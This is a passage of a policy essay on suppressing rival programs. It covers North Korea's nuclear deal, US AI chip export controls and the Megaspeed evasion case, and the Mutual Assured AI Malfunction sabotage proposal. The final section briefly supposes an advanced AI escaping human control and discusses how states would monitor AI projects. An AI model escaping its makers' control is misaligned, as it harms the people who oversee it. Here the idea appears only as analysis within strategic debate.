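In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. American officials said the North Koreans admitted it, but North Korea later denied having done so. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and extracted the plutonium from its spent reactor fuel that year. On 9 October 2006 it tested a bomb with a yield of under a kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's.

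One explanation for the failure is that North Korea cheated. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had supplied it with centrifuges, apparently from the late 1990s, before President Bush took office and while North Korea was receiving American oil. Enriching uranium broke a 1992 agreement with South Korea, which North Korea had committed to carry out under the Agreed Framework. In 2007, American intelligence agencies became less certain about how far the work had gone. But in 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a modern plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, which it can hardly have built from nothing in a year or two.

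The other explanation is that the United States did not keep its side of the agreement. Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the signing and disliked the agreement, so money for the oil often came late. The reactors were at least five years behind schedule, and some American officials had expected the North Korean government to collapse before anyone had to finish them. In January 2002 President Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". On this account, North Korea pursued enrichment as insurance because the United States was already backing out. Miller (2019), writing about nuclear bargains in general, recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief, and putting the nuclear issue ahead of other quarrels. The Agreed Framework lacked both for most of the time it was in force.

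Both accounts are true but incomplete. The evidence of cheating is strong, and the delays cannot entirely excuse it, since North Korea probably sought centrifuges while a friendlier administration was trying to improve relations. But the American response made matters worse. In November 2002 the CIA thought an enrichment plant might make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year by the middle of the decade. Washington stopped the oil in response to this future threat and so lost the freeze on a larger one, North Korea's plutonium. Within months North Korea had extracted enough plutonium for about five bombs. Officials reasonably worried that continuing to pay would reward cheating, but they could have suspended the reactor project and kept paying $50 million a year for the freeze while they argued about the centrifuges.

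Inspectors watched Yongbyon continuously and could be confident that nobody was extracting plutonium there. But they had no right to look for centrifuges elsewhere until North Korea came into full compliance, which the agreement had put off for years.

### When such deals last

In Bas and Coe's 2018 model, a state close to building a nuclear weapon gets better terms than a beginner. The threat of sanctions is enough to enforce a deal made early, when the program is rudimentary. A deal made late holds only if the state expects cheating to bring immediate conflict. Deals are least likely in between, when the state would rather hold out for the late terms and its opponent is not yet ready to fight.

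An earlier model by Bas and Coe (2016) covers what happens without a deal. The opponent monitors the program's progress imperfectly and attacks when success seems imminent. It may wait too long and face a finished bomb, or misread the signs and start a war over a program that was not close to a bomb.

The Agreed Framework looks like a late deal. Washington was preparing for war when it made the offer, and the terms were generous. By 2002, the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, South Korea opposed any attack on the North, and North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. The United States responded to North Korea's breach by cutting off oil. In the model, that penalty is strong enough only for an early deal. If North Korea's leaders foresaw this response, they had little reason to fear being caught.

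The model does not fit North Korea perfectly. In 1993 American intelligence agencies thought it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two bombs, in which case the deal came after the program had succeeded. A single case also cannot show that the threat of war, rather than the unfinished reactors, determined how long the agreement lasted. But the oil bill leaves out a burden that the model includes. Until the program is gone, the leader has to stay ready for a war it would much rather avoid.

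### Libya

Libya made a deal early in its nuclear weapons program. It had bought centrifuge equipment and a bomb design from Khan's network, but most of the equipment was still in crates. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, Muammar Gaddafi's government opened secret talks with Britain and the United States. That October the two countries intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In December Gaddafi renounced his nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and American aircraft flew out the nuclear equipment soon afterwards. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

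Washington gave up almost nothing for the agreement, as Bas and Coe's model predicts for a rudimentary program. The Bush administration credited the agreement to the invasion of Iraq. Others noted that Libya had offered to discuss its weapons in 1999 and badly wanted relief from sanctions. The intercepted ship probably also helped, because Gaddafi learned from it that his suppliers were no longer secret.

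In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Gaddafi's forces to protect an uprising against him, and in October rebels killed him. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 bargain, in which Libya gave up its nuclear program, had been a way to disarm the country before invading it. The ministry was wrong about Western motives, since nobody in 2003 had planned for an uprising eight years later. Keeping the program might not have saved Gaddafi either, because he was probably still years from a bomb. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm cares about the risk of being overthrown, whatever the reason for it.

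That risk can make restraint very expensive to buy. Suppose giving up the bomb adds *h* to a ruler's yearly chance of being overthrown, and that overthrow would cost him *L*. Ignoring other dangers, the present value of the added loss is

*hL* / (*r* + *h*)

At a discount rate of 5%, the ruler needs compensation worth 17% of *L* for an added risk of one percentage point a year, and 50% for five points. Fuel oil and reactors are poor compensation for half the value of the ruler's life and power, and the leader cannot easily offer more, because the ruler doubts its promise to leave him alone. What happened in Libya made the next agreement harder to reach, but it cannot explain why the Agreed Framework failed, since North Korea had tested a bomb five years before Gaddafi died.

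### North Korea's present terms

SIPRI estimates that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more. President Trump put the number at 57 in August 2026. The next day, South Korea's defence minister told parliament that the number was typically estimated at 80 to 120, then said he had been citing a private institute (Prokerala, *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). Even the lowest figure is more than four times the number of bombs the freeze had delayed.

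Trump met Kim three times in 2018 and 2019. Feng writes that the talks collapsed because the United States expected complete denuclearisation, and judges that Kim is in a far stronger position now. PBS News reported in *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026) that in November 2026 Kim ignored an offer to meet and days later called for more weapons. Bas and Coe's condition for a deal is that costly conflict would follow without one. That condition no longer holds, because an attack on North Korea could now bring nuclear retaliation.

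The North Korea specialist Edward Howell thinks Kim Jong Un will talk only if Washington accepts his country as a nuclear state (quoted in Cole 2026, *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening*). Washington might still be able to trade concessions for a limit on further production, as it did in 1994, but it says it will offer none without full denuclearisation.

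## US controls on AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls count as suppression because China did not agree to them, but their stated aim is to slow Chinese AI developers, not to stop them. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that America should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. The controls have involved no violence and little public money. Buyers have found a way around each rule, and the US government has responded each time with a new one.

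### Limits on chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. Companies need a licence from the bureau to export restricted chips, and it usually refused licences for China. The controls also cover many goods made abroad with American technology. So Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, needs a licence to sell restricted chips to China even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

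The 2022 rule covered chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The score is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Link speed matters because thousands of chips must exchange data to train a large model. Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16, or 4,992, and its link speed was exactly at the limit. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which had the same processing power but a slower link, so the rule did not cover it.

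| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, and again from that summer |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licences case by case since January 2026 |

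A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on link speed between chips and added one on processing power relative to chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed under the new limits but had very fast memory, so it was good at running trained models. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue.

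In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls much further. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets companies apply to sell chips with scores of up to 21,000 to China, including the H200, which has almost seven times the processing power of the H20. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Few shipments have gone through so far. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

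### Machines that make chips

Limits on chips matter less if China can make its own. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and the Dutch government has kept it from selling them to China since 2019. China could still buy ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used such machines to make a surprisingly advanced chip for a Huawei phone in 2023 by printing each layer in several passes.

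Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls that year, after American pressure. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) brought more foreign-made equipment under American rules. But the long negotiations gave Chinese companies time to stock up, and China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), the technology specialist Chris McGuire expects Congress to pass a bill by the end of the year banning sales of the best deep ultraviolet machines as well.

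### Resale and rented chips

The October 2023 rule also barred unlicensed sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, and required licences for sales to dozens of other countries from which chips might reach China, though not to much of Southeast Asia. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences almost everywhere. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration took 18 months to issue a substitute.

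Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had also obtained chip parts from TSMC through an intermediary. In response, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks that chip factories and packaging companies should make on their customers.

Chinese companies that could not buy a chip could still rent one. They could legally pay for time on Nvidia chips in, say, Malaysia, provided that neither the owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that China will rent the equivalent of 1 million H100s abroad in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. (The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is the usual unit for comparing compute.)

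On 16 November 2026 the bureau announced a rule against both resale and rental, and it took effect three days later. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters anywhere need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

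The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that American companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, and that systems that recommend products or posts are exempt too. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the measure as bringing rental into line with the existing limits on shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.)

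A Chinese developer could still try to rent just under 760 H100s at each of many unconnected sites. That would be awkward for training one large model but less so for serving customers. The rules also do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, as McGuire points out. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners.

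### Megaspeed

The Singaporean company Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers in about two years. According to McGuire, who draws on reporting by The New York Times, a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, transferred Megaspeed to a new company in Singapore three weeks after the October 2023 rule. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers or experience, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. But it received billions of dollars in financing, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba had agreed to become its main customer. Its suppliers did not ask for licences because it was Singaporean on paper. Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, later found corporate records connecting Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment.

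Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese companies. American officials suspect that Megaspeed also smuggled some into China, but the company denies it. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of the chips, but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the missing chips in other warehouses, but did not give a number.

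Enforcement was slow. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Megaspeed still received more chips after the cut-off. McGuire thinks they came from other Nvidia customers. At the average price of Megaspeed's earlier purchases, $787 million would buy about 23,000 chips, though newer models cost more.

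The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. American officials suspect her of spying for China, while Singapore says its own investigation of her is unrelated to espionage. Jensen Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him on 23 November at President Trump's urging. *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed. On 3 December, senators asked Jensen Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire called his answers evasive.

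The number of chips Megaspeed smuggled could therefore be zero or more than 50,000. Two people who know Alice Huang say she helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies, but nobody has established how many of these Megaspeed bought. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, far more than the $4.6 billion in import records.

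There is better evidence that smuggling in general is substantial. In a separate case, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald calculates that running them would take more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, found that chips had also reached universities under American sanctions. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Smugglers hide their trade, so this figure could be much too high or too low, but it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's earlier insistence that there was no evidence of smuggling.

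### What the policy costs

Congress gave the bureau about $235 million for fiscal 2026. At a discount rate of 5%, the present value of paying that forever is $4.7 billion, a little more than the equivalent figure for the world's nuclear inspections. The bureau has fewer than 600 staff, who also handle controls on Russia, Iran and everywhere else. As recently as 2025, it had one officer stationed abroad to cover all of Southeast Asia. Megaspeed alone spent about 20 times the bureau's yearly budget on servers, so the controls may cost this little because the government has not tried very hard to enforce them.

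Licensed sales can make money for the government, which takes 25% of the value of H200s sold to China. If each cost $30,000, the 40,000 that have arrived would have brought in $300 million, more than the bureau's budget.

Nvidia's losses could be much larger. After the April 2025 ban on the H20, the company told investors that it had written off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of the chips that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter, or $32 billion a year at that rate. If half of that were profit, the present value of losing that profit forever would be $320 billion, slightly above the basic estimate for containing Iraq.

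Counting all of Nvidia's lost sales to China as a cost of the controls assumes that Nvidia could not use the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for other customers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that chips are so scarce that every one sent to China is one fewer for American companies. As long as that is true, most of Nvidia's lost sales to China become sales elsewhere, and the policy costs the American economy little. The cost will rise when the shortage ends. China is also responsible for some of the loss, because its officials told companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington allowed its sale again.

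The cost of compliance is harder to estimate. The bureau expected its January 2026 rule to bring in 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of extra paperwork, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate covers little more than filling in forms. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule may require data centre operators to find out where each customer's ultimate parent company is and to watch for customers whose use changes after the chips arrive. The firm also calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so companies may have to pay for litigation.

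China has retaliated mainly by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced new controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, China banned exports to America of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. The US Geological Survey had estimated that losing China's supply of both would cut American output by $3.4 billion. China also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for cars, weapons and many other products. In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earths in response to American tariffs, rather than the chip controls. Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week because it ran short of magnets.

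China's strongest response came in October 2025, just after Washington extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on its blacklist. China announced licence requirements even for some foreign-made goods that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its rule until 9 November 2026. China had made the United States suspend an export control by threatening damage that is not counted in the bureau's budget. Washington might have to accept far more of that damage if it tried to stop Chinese AI altogether.

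### The effect on China

The controls have held back Chinese hardware. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, and each of Huawei's has roughly a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's best. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei will produce about 25 times less compute than Nvidia in 2026. It forecasts that Huawei will remain about four years behind until 2030, despite plans for larger chips, stacked layers of circuits and groups of up to 8,192 linked chips. SMIC cannot buy the machines it needs to pack circuits as densely as TSMC, and China will probably not produce its own before 2030.

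Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated how many AI chips are at one of China's largest AI sites for the research group Epoch AI. They worked out how much power the buildings could use by counting cooling units in satellite images, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales. Three working buildings probably hold 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 12% at the top of the range.

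The gap between the two countries' models is far smaller. In April, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported on a Stanford study that found almost no difference in performance. Other observers put Chinese models three to six months behind the American frontier this year. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could grow to nine months. This forecast was made within days of the new rule, and it also depends on whether American companies can stop Chinese developers from copying their models.

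Competition is this close partly because Chinese developers do not depend on Huawei alone. A million rented H100s amount to about 12 Horinger sites and exceed everything Huawei will make this year, equivalent to about 600,000 H100s if Nvidia's 6 million chips average 2.5 H100s each. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, names smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models as the three American supports of Chinese AI, and notes that Washington and the American companies moved against all three in November. If the rental rule works, the next year will be a much better test of the controls than the first four were.

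### Why a fixed limit restrains less each year

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At an eight-month rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 64 in four years.

The November rule lets a Chinese customer rent 760 H100s without a licence. At this rate, those chips could do in 2030 what would take about 48,000 today, more than half of what Horinger has. To be as strict in 2030 as it is now, the limit would have to fall to 12 H100s, or to 70 at the slow end of the range. At 12, the bureau would have to monitor any room with two servers in it. Inspectors tracking chips under a treaty would face the same difficulty.

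Suppose a goal needs *k* times as much compute as a country has. The requirement halves *a* times a year, and the country's own supply doubles *b* times a year. The country can then reach the goal after

log₂(*k*) / (*a* + *b*) years

If *k* is 25 and the compute required keeps halving every eight months, a country whose chip supply never grows gets there in about three years. If its supply doubles every year, it gets there in less than two. Some savings appear only in very large training runs, so a developer with few chips may have to wait longer.

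Whether that matters depends on what the controls are for. American developers benefit from the same savings and have far more chips to apply them to, so a limit that lets China reach today's frontier in three years may still keep it behind the frontier at that time. That is enough for Sullivan's aim. It is not enough for a leader that wants to prevent any rival from ever building superintelligence, because superintelligence presumably takes a fixed amount of capability, and the number of chips needed to reach it falls each year. That leader would have to control smaller and more numerous sites over time, so the yearly cost of suppression would grow. If it grew as fast as the discount rate, the total present value would be infinite.

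Copying shortens the delay further. Limits on chips do not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Spies can also steal a finished model, and a company can publish one for anybody to run. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that better algorithms will not make up for China's shortage of compute, because everyone steals everyone else's algorithmic advances and because finding new ones takes compute too. That is a good reason to doubt that China will overtake the United States through better algorithms. But if algorithms leak so easily, every American advance in efficiency also helps China do more with the chips it has.

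### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the controls want to extend the US lead in AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that this would give the country more time to manage AI's risks and more leverage in international negotiations. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* combines this goal with research on verification, so that rivals who distrust each other could make agreements. In this view, controls are a step towards consent, which fits Bas and Coe's finding that a deal requires the prospect of damaging conflict. The leverage helps only if Washington is willing to lift the controls in exchange for something. So far it has given up one control to regain access to rare earths, and has licensed sales of the H200 to China without getting any promise about AI in return.

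Jensen Huang, the best-known critic of the controls, has argued that they cost American companies a huge market and protect Huawei from competition there, and that the United States is better off if Chinese developers depend on Nvidia. The controls have surely increased demand for Huawei's chips. But China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before 2022, and its reluctance to buy the H20 suggests that it will limit its dependence on Nvidia whatever the United States allows. More Nvidia chips would also give Chinese developers more compute now, while Huawei cannot supply it.

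Another criticism is that the controls target the wrong kind of competition. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* contrasts the $650 billion that four American companies plan to spend this year with Alibaba's $53 billion over three years, and accepts that America would have a decisive advantage if compute were all that mattered. But it argues that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and wide adoption, which don't require the largest data centres. This is persuasive about economic competition, but less reassuring to anyone who thinks the first superintelligence will decide the matter, since training one may take the kind of site that China lacks.

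On the evidence so far, the supporters are right that the controls work on hardware, and that the measures against chipmaking machines will probably last longest. There is much less evidence that the controls have limited what Chinese models can do. A policy that costs the government $235 million a year can be worth having even if it delays a rival by only a few months, but such a delay is a poor basis for estimating what it would cost to stop the rival completely.

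### Dependence on other countries

The United States cannot enforce these controls alone. Taiwan's TSMC makes the best chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines used to produce them, and Japanese and South Korean companies supply other equipment and memory. The controls on chipmaking machines have held up comparatively well because only a few companies can make them, all in countries allied or friendly with the United States. Finished chips are harder to control because they are small and valuable and pass through many more hands. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its sales to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there, so a customer's billing address is a poor guide to where its chips are.

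Singapore and Malaysia have to enforce most of the limits on resale and rental, but they have mixed incentives to do so. Data centres bring them investment, much of it from companies that want Chinese customers. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that the government responded to the November rule by saying it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. *US chip export control* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes two ministries as saying that they are still studying the details. Singapore does not generally enforce American export rules, so its investigation of Megaspeed, which began in February 2025, concerns possible false declarations under its own law.

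Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, further licence requirements and blacklisting. Countries that help because of these threats are acquiescing rather than consenting, and their help will last only while they fear Washington more than they want the business. The nuclear regime had the advantage that the Soviet Union helped to restrain its own allies, whereas China, the target of the chip controls, can reward governments that tolerate evasion and punish those that cooperate. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, on 30 September 2025, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, and European carmakers soon ran short of parts.

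## The proposal to deter rival AI projects by threatening sabotage

Export controls can slow a rival's AI program, but a government that expected the program to produce superintelligence soon might want to disable it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that powerful states would sabotage each other's programs in this situation, and that none would try to dominate the rest if they all knew this. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating attack in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

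### How the threat would work

A state with sole control of a superintelligence might develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise not to do these things. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would also endanger the rivals. They would therefore rather attack a project to build one than wait for it to succeed.

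In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that rivals can attack an advanced AI project. The most advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Under the proposal, a state would first spy on its rival's AI project. If it saw something dangerous, it could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres or their power supply, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other government a chance to back down.

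The clearest reason to attack would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks expects this to take months, which would give other states time to notice and interfere.

Under MAIM, governments would also leave their own projects exposed to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and they warn against protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival thinks their owner is preparing to seek dominance. But weak defences also make it easier to steal a model, so a leader that accepts this arrangement gives up part of its lead.

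### Mutual restraint and permanent suppression

Under MAIM the leading state holds back as well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence slows a state's own AI development along with its rival's, so it does not help anyone win a race. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence would hold for some years, until states can move to an agreement with verification. Each side would at first hold back out of fear, and might later consent to do so in exchange for the other's restraint.

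A leader that wants to suppress every other program permanently could use the same threats and sabotage, but it would keep building its own AI while offering its rivals nothing for holding back. They would have good reason to hide their projects and try again. They would also have reason to attack the leader, because if the fear of one state controlling superintelligence justifies sabotage, the case is strongest against a state that has announced it will never share control. Until its superiority was overwhelming, the leader would have to defend its own data centres while attacking its rivals'.

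Three analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a state threatening a rival's superintelligence project is defending itself against a bid for total power. That argument does not justify a leading state sabotaging others to protect its own bid.

### Finding a project in time

Without the target's cooperation, a government has to find AI projects with satellites, spies and public records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite monitoring as highly feasible, since images show data centres under construction. Infrared sensors can also pick out buildings that stay at a steady temperature because their chips run all day. But satellites probably cannot distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. *Verifying International Agreements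 on AI* (2025) predicts that outsiders will struggle to find centres that are underwater or otherwise hidden, if their operators keep secrets well.

Small sites are the hardest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. It cites Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but found the buildings that house only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites, and an intelligence agency would find more. But if the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a project that takes a million H100s today will fit into a 10,000-chip site in about four and a half years. It would take nearly eight years at the slow end of Epoch's range for the halving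 time, and less than three at the fast end.

Finding the building also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, sees four difficulties:

- Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress if better algorithms matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had taken comparatively little hardware.
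- A breakthrough could come too fast for spies to report it and governments to respond.
- At least a dozen American companies develop frontier models, many of them at several sites, so there is a great deal to watch.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, because an agent who can judge how far a project has got can usually steal from it too.

Arnold also thinks Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate than American ones, so the United States might have to make decisions with worse information than China would have.

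Even good intelligence would produce many mistaken attacks if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose rivals run 100 large AI projects and two of them are close to superintelligence. The leader's analysts identify 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag 5% of the others. On average they will flag 1.8 dangerous projects and 4.9 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of the attacks will hit harmless projects.

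Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would attack on poor evidence anyway, and that a recognised set of steps, with talks and inspections, would make such attacks less likely. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested this threat by taking down the American power grid.

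A vague threshold can deter, but it works best when the forbidden act is obvious once it happens. Unlike a blackout, a gradual increase in the share of research that AI does is not obvious. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, David Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular. The threat of sabotage should give a state enough leverage to demand inspections, but the state may need inspections before it can tell when to carry out the threat. Abecassis would forbid something easier to see, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, though everyone would then lose some of the benefits of advanced AI.

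Two states that both want to avoid a race might do so by letting each other inspect their AI projects. A leading state that wants to suppress its rivals permanently can't expect them to allow inspections, so it would have to pay for all the intelligence itself and accept more mistakes about what they are doing.

### Whether sabotage would stop it

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. They list seven features that have made nuclear deterrence reliable and find that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the rest.

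| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable reason to respond | Progress comes in small steps, and no single step clearly justifies an attack |
| Governments can see missiles coming | They may miss a project or misjudge how dangerous it is |
| The victim knows who attacked | Attackers may be able to hide or imitate someone else |
| The means to retaliate will survive an attack | Uncertain |
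| Retaliation will almost certainly succeed | Uncertain, since the owner can rebuild or move the work elsewhere |
| The weapons do not launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape human control |
| Both sides understand all of this | They do not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja object that most of this list concerns retaliation, while MAIM relies on attacking before a project succeeds. A company that expects to lose its project has a reason to hold back even if no one can identify the attacker. This addresses the points about attribution and surviving a first strike, but not the doubt about whether sabotage works. In September 2025 they compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, a comparison that looks less encouraging since the 2026 war.

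Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay AI projects without stopping them. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges at Natanz, and AI hardware is more varied and more widely spread than those centrifuges were. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He admits this is a small sample.

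Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can be useful even if it only delays a rival. A determined rival would have to spend money and time on defences instead of research, and doing so would reveal its intentions. Delaney adds in a later essay that an attacker could claim, truthfully or not, to have tampered with a model, leaving the owner afraid to use it for military purposes.

Delay may be enough for a standoff that should last only until the two sides negotiate. For permanent suppression, the leader has to keep buying more of it. If each attack costs *A* and delays the rival by *d* years, the present value of attacking for ever is

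*A* / [1 − 1/(1 + *r*)<sup>*d*</sup>]

If *A* is $40 billion, about what the Pentagon had spent on the Iran war by June 2026, and the discount rate is 5%, the total is $840 billion when each attack delays rivals by a year, or about $1.7 trillion when the delay is six months.

This assumes that the rival never learns. Suppose instead that each attack buys only a fraction *k* as much time as the one before, because the rival has dispersed its chips or buried them. Then even an endless series of attacks buys no more than

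*d* / (1 − *k*) years

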